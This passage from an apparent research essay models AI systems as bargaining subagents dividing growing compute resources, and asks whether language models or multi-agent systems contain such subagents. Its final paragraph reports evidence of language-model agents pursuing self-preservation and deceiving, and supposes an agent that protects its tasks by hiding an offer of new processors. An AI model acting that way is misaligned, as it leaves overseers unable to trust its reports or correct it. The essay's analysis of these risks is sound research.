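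Growth may also bring new subagents. Suppose the server grows from 12 to 15 units of each resource, but the new hardware comes with a third goal, Carl, whose tasks each need one unit of each resource. The Nash solution gives Alice and Bob 3.33 tasks each and Carl 5. Alice and Bob do as well as before only when the server reaches 18 units of each resource.

One way to add a subagent is to copy an existing one. If the system with 24 processors adds a second Alice with a full weight of her own, the Nash solution cuts Bob from 3 tasks to 2. Lee and colleagues proved that in their model an agent can split into several without changing the composite if the new parts share its old weight. So copies of Alice don't hurt Bob as long as their total weight stays the same as her original weight, but he would need some way to enforce that.

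Finally, if Alice could use new hardware without Bob's consent, he could lose even under the egalitarian solution, as Ben did when Anna was willing to go to the concert alone.

Unanimous support for expansion therefore depends on several assumptions:

- Each subagent is at least as well off afterwards, or on average if they have a binding agreement about future growth. Strong monotonicity or a secure fallback guarantees this, and so does sufficiently large growth under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.
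- The growth doesn't improve one subagent's fallback at another's expense.
- The set of subagents and their weights stay the same.
- The subagents expect similar growth, and trust that the rule for dividing it will hold.
- The growth costs less than it is worth to each of them. On the server, a secure fallback removes Bob's reason to refuse the processors, but it also removes Alice's reason to pay for them.

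### Do present systems contain bargaining subagents?

The theoretical results are weak evidence that they do. Lee and colleagues proved that any set of positive probabilities over outcomes can be written as the geometric mean of the probabilities held by different subagents, for any number of subagents from two up. So if a language model gives a positive probability to every possible next word, its behaviour at any step can be split into subagents in endlessly many ways. Wentworth's theorem similarly shows that any acyclic preferences over finitely many options can be represented as a committee's. Because these representations always exist for such probabilities and preferences, their existence doesn't show whether a system's internal parts bargain.

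Lee and colleagues say that the subagents in their model need not correspond to anything people can interpret, or to any identifiable circuit in a trained network. They use the model to explain the Waluigi effect, an observed tendency for language models trained to be helpful to become easier to coax into hostility. They show that, under some assumptions, if training gives more weight to a benevolent persona but keeps overall behaviour close to what it was, an opposed persona must gain weight too. This result fits the observation, but a model without bargaining parts might also explain it.

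Behaviour could distinguish the theories better. A maximiser with fixed weights and no ties reaches the same outcome whatever order its options arrive in, whereas a committee with vetoes may stop at different outcomes depending on the order. A system that declined processors and memory separately but accepted them together would look like a committee, but a merely short-sighted system would do the same. A sharper test would need a way to identify a particular subagent in advance and predict which expansions the system would refuse because of it.

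Systems built from several separate AI agents are a clearer case, because their parts are easy to identify. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that each agent in such a system sees information that the others don't, which becomes a problem when the agents' goals differ from those of the person in charge. The paper cites evidence that agents based on language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and are willing to deceive. This is evidence of conflicting goals, but not yet of bargaining over a growing stock of resources. It does suggest that a conflict might first show up in what an agent keeps from the others. If an agent in Bob's position were the only one to receive the offer of new processors, it could protect its 4 tasks by never passing the offer on.
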